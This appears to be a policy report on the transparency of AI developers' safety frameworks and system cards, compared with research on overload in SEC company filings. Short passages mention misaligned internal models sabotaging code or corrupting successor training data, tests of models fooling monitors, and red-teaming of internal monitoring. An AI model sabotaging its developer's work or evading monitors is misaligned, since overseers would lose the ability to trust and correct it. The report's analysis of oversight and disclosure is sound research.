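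Longer explanations do not solve the problem, as Anthropic's account of version 3.0 shows. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate correlated only weakly with the length of the account (−0.24). It tended to be lower where companies listed more separate items (−0.58), but this correlation nearly disappeared once Zhu adjusted for the number of changes each company had made (−0.13). These figures are imprecise because there are so few pairs, but they fit the idea that a list helps only if it covers the individual changes.

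Zhu also traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, for which Anthropic had published a redline. The redline marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, the two written summaries that Anthropic published alongside it did not mention two of them. But the redline also marked minor edits, and readers still had to work out which changes mattered and whether they made the policy stronger or weaker.

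The strict rate of silence did not fall after SB 53 took effect. It was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. This comparison can't show whether the law's duty to justify changes had any effect, because there are so few revisions and no way to know what companies would have disclosed without the law. Another problem is that the duty applies to the framework a company uses to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic had a separate document for that. However, the later rate is still 67% without Anthropic's version 3.0.

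SB 53 also leaves "material modification" undefined and applies the term to the framework as a whole. A company could decide that dropping one promise from a long document is not material and publish no justification for it. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment.

The AI Office in Brussels depends less on these accounts than the public does, because it receives every version of a signatory's framework and can compare them itself. Other readers need the old text to do the same, but California's SB 53 requires a company only to publish a revised framework, not to keep the previous version online. Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog, which is more than SB 53 requires, but the public cannot check it without the three withdrawn versions.

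## How much current AI disclosures tell an outsider

A complete list of changes helps readers only if the documents contained useful information to begin with. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much they contain and got very different results, partly because each group counted different things. For example, xAI scores 14 out of 100 on one scale and about 80% on another.

A score can reflect whether a company mentions a topic, whether it says something specific enough to be wrong, or whether readers can use what it says. A company that writes "we test our models for cyberattack risk" has only mentioned the topic. Anthropic was more specific in June 2026, when it disclosed hidden restrictions on work that might help rival developers. It estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted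 on the software developer Willison's blog (2026). Those figures could turn out to be wrong, and customers couldn't check them, but the disclosure was useful because it told customers enough to object. A test score published without the settings that produced it is also specific, but it is of little use to readers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running measure is an index of companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30, the model and its release; and 36, its use afterwards. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores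 and could respond, which raised the average by almost ten points.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Questions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | Reports the companies wrote for the index |
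| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | Company reports for seven; the researchers' own search for six |

The rise and fall in scores partly reflect how the index was compiled, so neither is a clean measure of transparency. Much of the 2024 rise came from companies filling in the index's own form, where they made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025 the researchers made the questions harder, because earlier editions had awarded points for useless answers, such as saying that a language model could do "text generation". Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria, but also describes individual companies as much less transparent, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in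 2024 but not in 2025.

The total score is a poor guide to what companies disclose about severe risks, because only ten questions fall under risks and safeguards and only a few others, such as one on risk thresholds, are relevant. IBM came first with a family of models that includes one it built for about $10 million. That model is almost certainly too small for the state AI laws to cover.

The answers to individual questions are more useful. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities at release, but only four published tests of risks. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, and three published evidence of how well these worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to rerun its risk tests, and no company released them for its safeguard tests.

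The index also seems to have prompted some disclosures. Eight companies now describe how they protect model weights from theft. The earlier scoring of White House pledges found nothing on this from 11 of 16 companies. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to companies that published the information for the index. They think disclosing this level of detail weakens security little, if at all.

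### Scoring what companies promise

The index covers what companies publish about particular models. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the promises in twelve safety frameworks. They scored each of 65 criteria from 0 to 100% and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

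In the current version of the paper, Anthropic scores highest at 34%, Cohere scores lowest at 8%, and the median is 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying from others. But on some criteria there is little to copy. No company scores above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that it has not already identified. All of them score below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes a promise to keep risk "acceptable" very hard to break.

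These scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could set its danger threshold too high to catch any dangerous model and still score well for having one. The scoring also relied heavily on judgement. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed the results. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

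The ranking depends heavily on which documents are considered. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another project that considered a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic's score does not describe either of the company's current frameworks.

### Scoring by language model

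Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried to make this kind of scoring cheap enough to repeat constantly, and scored 50 models for less than $3. Their software searches the web for documents about a model and passes the results to three language models. Each language model labels the information on a topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label.

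The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to severe risks and safety tests. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest gap was in reporting on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

How far to trust the 80% for xAI is unclear. The index covered an older model, Grok 3, so xAI's documents may have improved by the time the Atlas scored it, and the Atlas uses different questions. But its method may also be too generous. Wan and colleagues tested an AI search agent on six companies. It found useful information their own team had missed, but also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant and that only an expert could weed out. Voting doesn't solve that problem if all three language models read the same misleading search results. The Atlas paper also describes 23 subsections in its text but lists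 36 in its scoring table, without explaining the difference.

The paper's simplest finding, which relies less on automated judgement, is that 100 model cards on Hugging Face used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. With so many names, even a reader who knows that a card contains a fact may have trouble finding it.

### What a test score leaves out

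For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 individual test results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For most tests, these were only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents required a few more.

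At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an independent party, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the independent parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

Readers can check few scores against a second source, because only one party reported results for 98.2% of the combinations. Where several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% threshold does not account for random variation.

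The missing settings are partly a problem with the database, which draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions. A setting that a developer published in a system card could count as missing if nobody copied it over. Similarly, the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, but they had matched just 211 of the 635 benchmarks to the detailed records that supply much of that documentation. The finding that most results have a single source is more robust. It may even understate the problem for severe risks, because developers often assess these with private tests that no outsider can run.

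| Measure | Is the topic there? | Is the statement specific enough to be wrong? | Can a reader use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index | Yes | Partly: the 2025 questions demand more precise answers | Partly: some questions ask for code and prompts |
| Framework scores | Yes | Partly: firm promises earn more than optional ones | Not measured |
| Transparency Atlas | Yes | Only as language models judge it | Only as language models judge it |
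| Evaluation Cards | Yes, for settings and documentation | Not measured | Yes, for repeating and comparing tests |

None of the four measures whether a company's statements are true.

### One claim in a system card

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but one of its most important claims is on page 2, where Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report.

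A reader can find Anthropic's new rating in minutes and learn which way its judgement has moved. Assessing the rating takes much longer, because the argument for it is in the Risk Report, whose public version is redacted. The summary gives no probability for "low", so it is hard to say what evidence, short of a catastrophe, would show that the rating was wrong. A customer deciding whether to give the model access to its systems would probably learn more from a description of the incidents.

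Outsiders also lack facts that might help them form their own view. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as undisclosed. Training methods matter because they shape how a model behaves when nobody is monitoring it.

The evidence for a claim about a model's risk can be spread over several cards. Anthropic wrote in its July card for Opus 5 that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Readers had to go back to the June card for Fable 5 to follow that argument, and that card at first gave two different ratings.

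The practice seems to have continued with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the new card's section on alignment risk a "delta", meaning an account of what has changed. That saves time for readers like Mowshowitz, who also reviewed the June and September cards, but a newcomer has to find the earlier account that it updates. Expert readers don't always accept what they find, and Mowshowitz begins the heading of his discussion of one autonomy claim with "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

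A reader cannot tell from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released two days after Anthropic's September card, which company's model is better aligned. The card includes a suite of alignment tests (OpenAI, 2026), and on 22 September OpenAI added results for updated versions of some of them. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no overall misalignment rating to compare with Anthropic's "low".

Cyberattack ability is easier to compare. Anthropic reports results on two tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Astra scored 100% and 42.4% on them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Those scores are comparable with Anthropic's only if the companies gave their models similar tools, time and numbers of attempts. A score of 100% also shows only that the test has become too easy to measure how capable Astra is. The overall ratings are harder to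 compare because the companies define their levels differently. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in its lower tier, but this doesn't show that Astra is the more dangerous model.

### Models used inside the company

A system card usually appears when a model is released, but the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by then. Models used internally can have access to training systems, model weights and safety research. A misaligned or compromised model could insert flaws into code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

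SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risk, and the EU's Code requires model reports to describe how the company uses the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. They propose a list of questions, and these are some of the main ones:

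| Subject | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Abilities | How the internal model relates to public ones; its scores on tests of AI research and coding; the share of computing for running models that goes to internal use |
| Use | Which tasks the model does; how long it works without human direction; what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model; whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors; its results on tests for misalignment |
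| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

The proposal covers any model used for work that shapes the company's research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Most earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under those definitions, a model would stop being covered on the day of its release, even though staff might keep using it for the same sensitive work with fewer restrictions than customers face.

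Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, a company could disclose publicly that it uses a model to generate training data, and tell only an auditor where in the process it does so. It could tell regulators which model family an internal model belongs to, then publish this after a short delay. It would report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

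Some of these questions are much harder to answer with boilerplate than others. The proportion of changes that a human reviews is a number an auditor could check, while a question about "governance mechanisms" can be answered with a paragraph that any company could write. Companies also have the most reason to avoid the better questions, since a low rate of human review could alarm the public and regulators. The researchers accept that summaries can't remove this problem, but argue that companies benefit from finding weaknesses early. That benefit may be a good reason for a private audit, but it is a weaker reason to publish the results.

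Outside access can reveal things a company did not know and so could not have disclosed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies sometimes volunteer information about unreleased models. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion about the model's cyber abilities, which was unusually fast. But on 1 September it was still promising more details of its tests in the system card, which came out at launch two days later. For almost four weeks, outsiders knew the company's conclusion but had much less of the evidence than the card would contain.

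### Whether disclosure improved after SB 53

None of the four measurements can show whether SB 53 made disclosures more informative. The index covered companies' main models as of May 2025, four months before Governor Newsom signed the law, and the Atlas also dates from 2025. The framework scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's second framework. The headline figures in *Evaluation Cards* combine results from before and after the law took effect.

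SB 53 led Anthropic and OpenAI to write new frameworks, but more or longer documents would not be good evidence that disclosure has improved. Scoring the same companies on the same questions for models released before and after 1 January 2026 would be more convincing. The index offers a baseline. By its scoring, Google, Meta and xAI did not publish risk test results when they released the models it covered, and did not name the outside parties they had hired to assess risk. The law now requires large developers to cover both subjects.

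SB 53 would be a plausible cause of improvement if the 2026 cards from those three companies contain specific results and explain what the outside evaluators did, while their answers on matters the law doesn't cover, such as the energy used in training, stay much the same. Its influence would still be hard to separate from that of the EU's Code, which covers similar topics and took effect only months earlier. Developers too small for the law's main duties could serve as a comparison group, though some of them may imitate the leaders.

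Researchers would still need to check whether readers benefit from cards that earn higher scores of this kind. They could give evaluators or business customers a card from before the law and one from after it, and ask which safeguards were in place and what evidence would change the company's conclusion. Faster and more accurate answers would be better evidence that readers benefit than a higher score. A research centre at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, has done some of the groundwork. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable the documents were.

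## Why company filings grew longer and what investors missed

System cards are too new for much research on how people read them, but US public companies have had to publish information for investors since the 1930s. Researchers can check what investors did with this information because the SEC logs downloads and share prices move when traders learn something. The main document is the 10-K, a company's annual report to the SEC on its business, finances, lawsuits and risks. It more than doubled in length between 1996 and 2013.

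### When more information makes decisions worse

The standard account of disclosure overload in company filings is *Blinded by the Light* (2003) by Troy Paredes, a law professor who later served as an SEC commissioner. *Blinded by the Light* argued that regulators had concentrated on making companies disclose information and had paid little attention to how investors used it. Paredes was writing just after Enron collapsed, when Congress and the SEC were adding new duties. General Electric had recently promised more detail, and its chief executive said he would accept a report the size of the New York phone book if necessary.

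Paredes starts from the economist Herbert Simon's point that people have limited capacity to process information, so they settle for a good enough choice. When a decision gets complicated, they switch to a simpler way of making it. Suppose an investor scores two companies out of ten on three attributes and gives each attribute a weight:

| | Weight | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit growth | 5 | 9 | 7 |
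| Manageable debt | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Few lawsuits | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 57 | 71 |

An investor who does the whole calculation picks B. Faced with a hundred attributes, the same investor might look only at the most important one, profit growth, and pick A. Other methods fall in between, such as checking the attributes in order of importance and rejecting any company that scores below a minimum. With a minimum of 5, both companies pass on growth, but A then fails on debt.

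Overload sets in when the harm from using a cruder method of deciding outweighs the benefit of the extra information. As the amount of information increases, the quality of decisions rises, peaks and then falls. Many of the studies Paredes cites put the peak at between five and ten attributes per option. Overload can happen even if every fact is material, so removing trivia may not be enough to prevent it. But trivia is also harmful in its own right, because irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones on a person's judgement. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that it was stronger in people who had to account for their judgements, so auditors and regulators may not be immune.

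The evidence comes mostly from experiments. Some researchers studied shoppers choosing anything from jam to housing. Others gave people different amounts of accounting data and asked them to predict bankruptcies, future cash flows or share prices. When a decision had no clear right answer, researchers often judged it by how much of the information people used, how consistent they were and how much they agreed with one another. These are imperfect substitutes for accuracy, since a group can agree and be wrong. Time pressure also seems to add a good deal to overload, and an analyst with a week and a spreadsheet is under less of it than a laboratory volunteer.

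David Grether, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde objected that people are never really overloaded, because they use shortcuts to cope. Paredes replied that people may be doing their best and still do better with less information. That seems right, but he accepts a weaker version of the objection, that a shortcut can be nearly as accurate as the full calculation for much less effort. How much investors lose is therefore an empirical question, and Paredes called for more research before any large cut in disclosure.

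Some of the experts that ordinary investors rely on complained too. At an SEC roundtable in 2002, the research director of the investment firm Morningstar mentioned a 220-page 10-K from the telecoms company Nortel, about the length of a recent Anthropic system card, and thought it could be much shorter.

### Why the 10-K doubled

Accounting researchers Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found that the median 10-K grew from a little over 23,000 words in 1996 to more than 49,000 in 2013 (summarised in *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Every section got longer, even after they allowed for changes in the companies and the economy.

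To find out what the new text was about, they used software that groups words which tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document deals with each group. It found 150 main topics. Three of them accounted for nearly all the growth, and each came with a new requirement:

- how a company estimates the current value of its assets, and when it writes them down;
- the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to assess;
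- risk factors, the list of things that could go wrong for the company, which the SEC made a compulsory part of the 10-K.

Each topic expanded sharply in the years when its rule took effect, so the rules explain the growth much better than a general trend towards more complicated businesses does.

The reports also became more repetitive. By 2013 the median 10-K contained about 3,300 words that appeared verbatim in another section, or roughly 7% of the text. This count must understate the repetition, because it leaves out anything a company said twice in different words. A reader needed 21.6 years of formal education to fully understand the typical report, about enough for a doctorate. The text on the three fast-growing topics was unusually repetitive and complex.

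The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, told the SEC that much of the repetition in company filings came from poor coordination between the SEC and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules. The SEC decides what companies must discuss in the body of the report, and the FASB decides what they must explain in the notes to the accounts, so both can require disclosure on the same subject. The Roundtable had an obvious interest in blaming regulators, but Dyer and colleagues also list poor coordination among the causes. The SEC oversees the FASB, so the two were far better placed to coordinate than three US states and the EU are.

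Companies made the problem worse by disclosing every related detail, important or not, which their lawyers often advise as protection against lawsuits. Dyer and colleagues doubt that this always works, because a company may have to defend each extra sentence later. Companies adopted the habit even though the Supreme Court had tried to avoid encouraging it in a 1976 case about what a company must tell its shareholders before a vote. The Court held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It feared that if it was enough that an investor "might" care, managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

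### Who reads the filings

Very few people open a company's annual report (10-K) on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) examined EDGAR's server logs for 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times in total immediately after the company filed it. Reports from companies with no publicly traded shares received almost as many requests. The paper concluded that investors generally do not research the companies whose shares they buy.

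The figure of 28.4 is best read as a count of people who fetched the document from one place, so it doesn't quite support that conclusion. An investor can get the same report from the company's website or from a data service, which may download it once and pass it on to thousands of clients. Researchers also try to remove automated requests from the logs, as Li and Sun did in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, and some of those requests presumably come from programs run for professional investors. The figure is still very low for the central document in a system meant to inform the investing public.

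Long filings seem to deter small investors most. In 2010 the accounting researcher Brian Miller reported that longer and less readable filings were associated with less trading, and that small investors accounted for most of the drop. If small investors withdraw while professionals keep trading, a longer report can widen the gap between them, the opposite of what lawmakers intended.

Professionals also seem to have trouble. Yuan Zhang's *Information overload?* measured how much companies filed with the SEC over two decades, in both documents and words. When a company filed more, analysts' forecasts were less accurate and further apart. The loss of accuracy was greatest for small companies, companies with very uncertain prospects, and filings other than regular reports and announcements of major events. Impink, Paananen and Renders's *Regulation‐induced Disclosures* (2022) built an index of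 how much of each company's 10-K came from regulatory requirements. Where the index was higher, analysts took longer to respond, made less accurate forecasts and disagreed more.

Complicated companies have more to disclose and are harder to forecast, so longer filings would go with worse forecasts to some extent even if their length did no harm. Zhang's analysis controls for differences in companies' finances and activities and tracks changes over time. The other study's index focuses on required text, which helps, but a company usually faces more requirements because it has started to do more complicated things. Neither study is an experiment, but their results are consistent with the laboratory evidence, and it would be surprising if longer filings improved forecasts by the analysts studied.

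Investors also tend to skip documents that arrive late. Until 2007, foreign companies listed in the United States that used international accounting standards had to show, in their annual Form 20-F, how their results would look under US rules. Kim, Pinto and Sul, in *The impact of SEC reporting changes on information acquisition and market dynamics*, compared these companies with others after the SEC dropped that requirement. Investors fetched fewer of the forms that came out after the companies had announced their earnings at home. By then investors could already have seen the results, and the forms no longer restated them under US rules. Readers could likewise skip a state filing that repeats a system card published weeks earlier.

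### The changes investors missed

Some information in the filings was valuable and investors were slow to notice it. In a study called *Lazy Prices*, Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen examined the annual and quarterly reports of US listed companies over the two decades from 1995. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018) describes how they did it. (It also says that 10-Ks grew more than sixfold from 1995 to 2014. It does not explain how it measured length, so the median word count is the safer figure.)

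The researchers first measured how much each report differed from an earlier one by the same company. Two of their four measures compared how often each term appeared. A third counted the fewest edits needed to turn the old text into the new one, with a change from "demand" to "worldwide demand" counting as one edit. The fourth used a word processor's document comparison feature. The researchers then tested a hypothetical trading strategy: buying shares in companies that had changed their reports very little and betting against companies that had changed them a lot.

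Over the following year, the strategy would have earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month more than expected from the shares' usual patterns, or roughly 4% to 7% a year. The gains built up for as long as 18 months and did not reverse. Prices should have swung back if traders had simply overreacted to the new wording, which suggests that the changes contained real news that investors absorbed slowly.

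More than 86% of the changes made the language more negative. Following changes to the risk factors gave the highest estimated returns, at 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. Mentions of lawsuits and of the chief executive or finance chief also mattered. The return figures depend on a model of what the shares should otherwise have earned, and are not profits that anyone is known to have made. The NBER's summary does not give returns after trading costs.

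The market also seems to have responded faster to a report when investors compared it with the previous year's. Through a freedom of information request, the study's researchers obtained records of when each internet address had downloaded each report. When more investors had downloaded a company's current and previous 10-Ks together, its share price moved more right away and drifted less afterwards. Investors chose which companies to compare, so something else about those companies may explain part of the difference. But the finding fits the rest of the evidence, and it suggests that weakened promises in AI safety frameworks could go unnoticed in much the same way.

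*Financial reporting complexity and investor underreaction to 10-K information* (You and Zhang, 2008) had earlier found the same slowness by a different method. Trading and price movements were unusual in the days around a 10-K filing, so some investors were reading. The direction of those first price movements matched the company's later profits, but prices then kept drifting for 12 months.

### The case for long filings

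Length is a poor guide to which parts of a filing are useless. Of the three topics behind the growth of the 10-K, only risk factors appear to have given investors new information. Dyer and colleagues found that risk disclosures were associated with more trading and with share price movements in the three days around the filing, and helped to predict how strongly the shares would later move with the market as a whole. The text on internal controls and asset values showed no sign of giving investors new information and did not predict later results.

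This is compatible with *Lazy Prices*, because investors can react to a change on the day it is filed and still react too little. It also weakens the case for shortening filings by cutting whatever looks like boilerplate. Risk factors had a reputation for being long and generic, so someone who cut the 10-K on reputation alone might have started with them, even though they were the most informative of the three.

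A University of Alabama dissertation, *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, argues that complex reports help investors in the long run. Most studies look at the days after a 10-K appears, but the dissertation looks at the company's later earnings announcements. It finds that at companies with complex 10-Ks, investors disagree less and the information gap between the well informed and the rest is smaller. One possible explanation is that few people read a detailed report when it appears, but many consult it when something happens. Another is that companies with complex reports attract more scrutiny anyway. If the first explanation is right, a 200-page system card could be worth having even if almost nobody reads it at launch.

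Investors have not been asking for wholesale cuts. A study of the comment letters the SEC received on its disclosure rules in 2016, described by CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), found that one of the few points respondents agreed on was that companies should publish less generic risk disclosure. They also agreed to some extent that risks are hard to rank or quantify.

### What SEC simplification achieved

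In 2020 the SEC tried to make risk factors shorter and more specific. It required companies to disclose their "material" risks instead of their "most significant" ones, arrange them under headings, and put any generic ones at the end under "General Risk Factors". A company whose risk section ran to more than 15 pages also had to add a summary of no more than two pages.

*SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2023) tracks 440 S&P 500 companies through the first three years. Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, gives more details from the previous year's edition.

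| | Before the rule | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pages of risk factors | About 12 | About 13 | About 13.5 | About 13.5 |
| Average number of risk factors | Just over 31 | Just over 31 | Just under 31.5 | Just over 31.5 |
| Companies that added pages | Not applicable | 77% | 60% | 45% |
| Companies with a summary | Not applicable | 22% | 24% | 24% |

The risk factor sections grew and then levelled off. Nearly a third of the companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading every year, although the SEC had meant to discourage generic risks altogether. More than 75 companies put 20 or more risks under a single heading. Kingsley and colleagues concluded that the rule had not, on the whole, made the disclosures more readable.

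The 2020 rule's design was part of the problem. The old wording, "most significant", implied a ranking, but any number of risks can be "material", so the new wording gave cautious lawyers no reason to delete anything. Companies whose sections ran too long also had to add a summary, which averaged a page and a half. Outside events added length too. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine gave companies new risks to describe, and about 150 companies added a separate climate risk in the season after the SEC proposed climate disclosure rules. The climate proposal was therefore lengthening the sections that the SEC had meant the 2020 rule to shorten. Nobody can say how long the sections would have become without the 2020 rule, because there is no comparable group of companies that it did not cover.

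The disclosures also did not become much more specific. All 440 companies discussed cybersecurity risk, but only 47 described particular incidents they had suffered, and only four of those called theirs material. More than half did not say whether they had ever had a material incident. In July 2023 the SEC added a separate section on cyber risk management to the annual report. Some companies already covered those subjects in their risk factors, so the new section gave those companies a second place to put the same information.

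The upward trend later resumed, according to *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), a later report in the same series. The 2026 edition, *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, found that more than 75% of companies had left their risk factors unchanged in their quarterly reports during a turbulent year. Their annual reports may have already covered everything, or they may have described the risks so generally that no event could make the descriptions out of date.

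The SEC is now trying again, on a larger scale. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins ordered a review of the main rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. He said these rules had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data centre, and he cited the Supreme Court's warning about the avalanche. In May the SEC proposed letting more than 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size. *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (Beyoud, 2026) reports that in September the SEC proposed abolishing the "glossy report", the annual report that companies send to shareholders. Much of that report repeats the 10-K.

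The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal published on 13 November, shows how hard it is to simplify one disclosure regime alone. Most companies would report on the pay of two people, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, instead of five or more. But *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that a tax rule would still apply to the three other highest-paid officers, so companies would still have to identify them and work out their pay. The tax rule also identifies these officers by referring to the SEC's disclosure rules, so abolishing the SEC's pay table would leave it unclear which measure of pay to use.

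Companies complained mainly about the burden of the existing rules. Investors were more supportive of the rules but agreed that the disclosures were repetitive, and many found it hard to follow a share award from grant to payout. The SEC's reform would replace many detailed instructions with a general duty to disclose what is material. Morrison Foerster expects companies to differ in how they interpret this duty, perhaps for years, so investors may get shorter reports that are harder to compare.

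None of the 2026 proposals had become final by late November, so the 2020 rule is the only completed test, and it failed to shorten risk factors.

### Without a share price

Company filings grew longer because each new requirement added text, overlapping rules produced repetition, and lawyers had little reason to delete anything. This should worry anyone writing AI disclosure law. AI law differs in that states can fine a company for breaking its promises, so safety frameworks are likely to end up with fewer promises and more general warnings about risk.

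The evidence on readers is harder to transfer to AI disclosure, because in a stock market one person's reading can protect another. An analyst who notices a worrying change in a company's risk factors sells the shares, or advises clients to, and the price falls. An investor who has never heard of a 10-K then pays the lower price, so 28 downloads might be enough if the right people made them. Prices adjust slowly, as *Lazy Prices* found, but they do adjust, and people who read the filings can profit.

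No comparable market price reflects AI safety. Suppose an independent researcher finds, on page 140 of a system card, that a developer has stopped testing for a dangerous ability. The researcher can't make money by trading on this, and nobody else becomes safer until a regulator, a customer or a journalist listens and acts. Alphabet and Meta have share prices, but these reflect the profits that investors expect, and most victims of a catastrophe would own no shares in the company that caused it. Someone who reads system cards in the public interest therefore keeps almost none of the benefits of that work. Paredes notes that even investors do too little research, because they can't keep all of its benefits.

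Insurance could put something like a price on AI risk, since an insurer that had to pay for accidents would want to know which models were riskier. But cyber insurance is not an encouraging precedent, and an AI catastrophe would be much harder to insure against than a cyberattack. Nearly half of the companies that Kingsley and colleagues studied warned that their policies were unlikely to cover all their losses from cyberattacks, and more than 10% said they might be unable to get cover on acceptable terms.

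The lack of a price is a problem for researchers too. Cohen and colleagues could tell from later price movements that investors had missed something. If every reader of a system card misses an important sentence, there may be no sign of it, and even an accident probably wouldn't reveal it. Researchers will therefore find it difficult to learn whether shorter or better organised cards make people safer, and will have to rely on testing whether readers can find and understand the information in them.

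In other ways AI is the easier case. The SEC receives reports from about 4,000 listed companies, while an AI regulator oversees few enough developers to assign a specialist to each. Unlike the subjects of many overload experiments, that specialist doesn't have to reach a decision in an afternoon, and so has time to read a 200-page card. Overload is more likely to affect business customers, journalists and small research groups, who have other work to do. Journalists and small research groups also provide much of the scrutiny that regulators don't get to.

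### Can machines do the reading?

AI models can read a system card or a 10-K in full at little cost, so one could argue that length no longer matters. Researchers already use them on company filings. *Their capital at risk* (2025), a report by the British research organisation Autonomy, used language models to extract risks from the filings of S&P 500 companies. It found that 380 of the companies had added or expanded on risks from AI within a year. The same work would have taken a person months.

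AI models should solve much of the problem of finding information in these documents. A model can list every difference between two versions of a framework, collect the passages on one risk from several documents, and point out where two of them conflict. *Lazy Prices* found that investors often failed to make comparisons like these. Outsiders no longer need a staff of analysts to make them, so a document's length matters much less than whether its earlier versions are still available.

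Investors already had software that could find changes in the wording of filings. One of the four measures in *Lazy Prices* came from an ordinary word processor that anyone on Wall Street could have used at the time, yet prices took up to 18 months to reflect the changes. Today's AI models are far better because they can assess whether a change matters, while the older software could only mark it. Even so, the main problem seems to have been that traders often didn't look, although they had a large financial reason to. Readers of AI disclosures have much less reason to look for changes.

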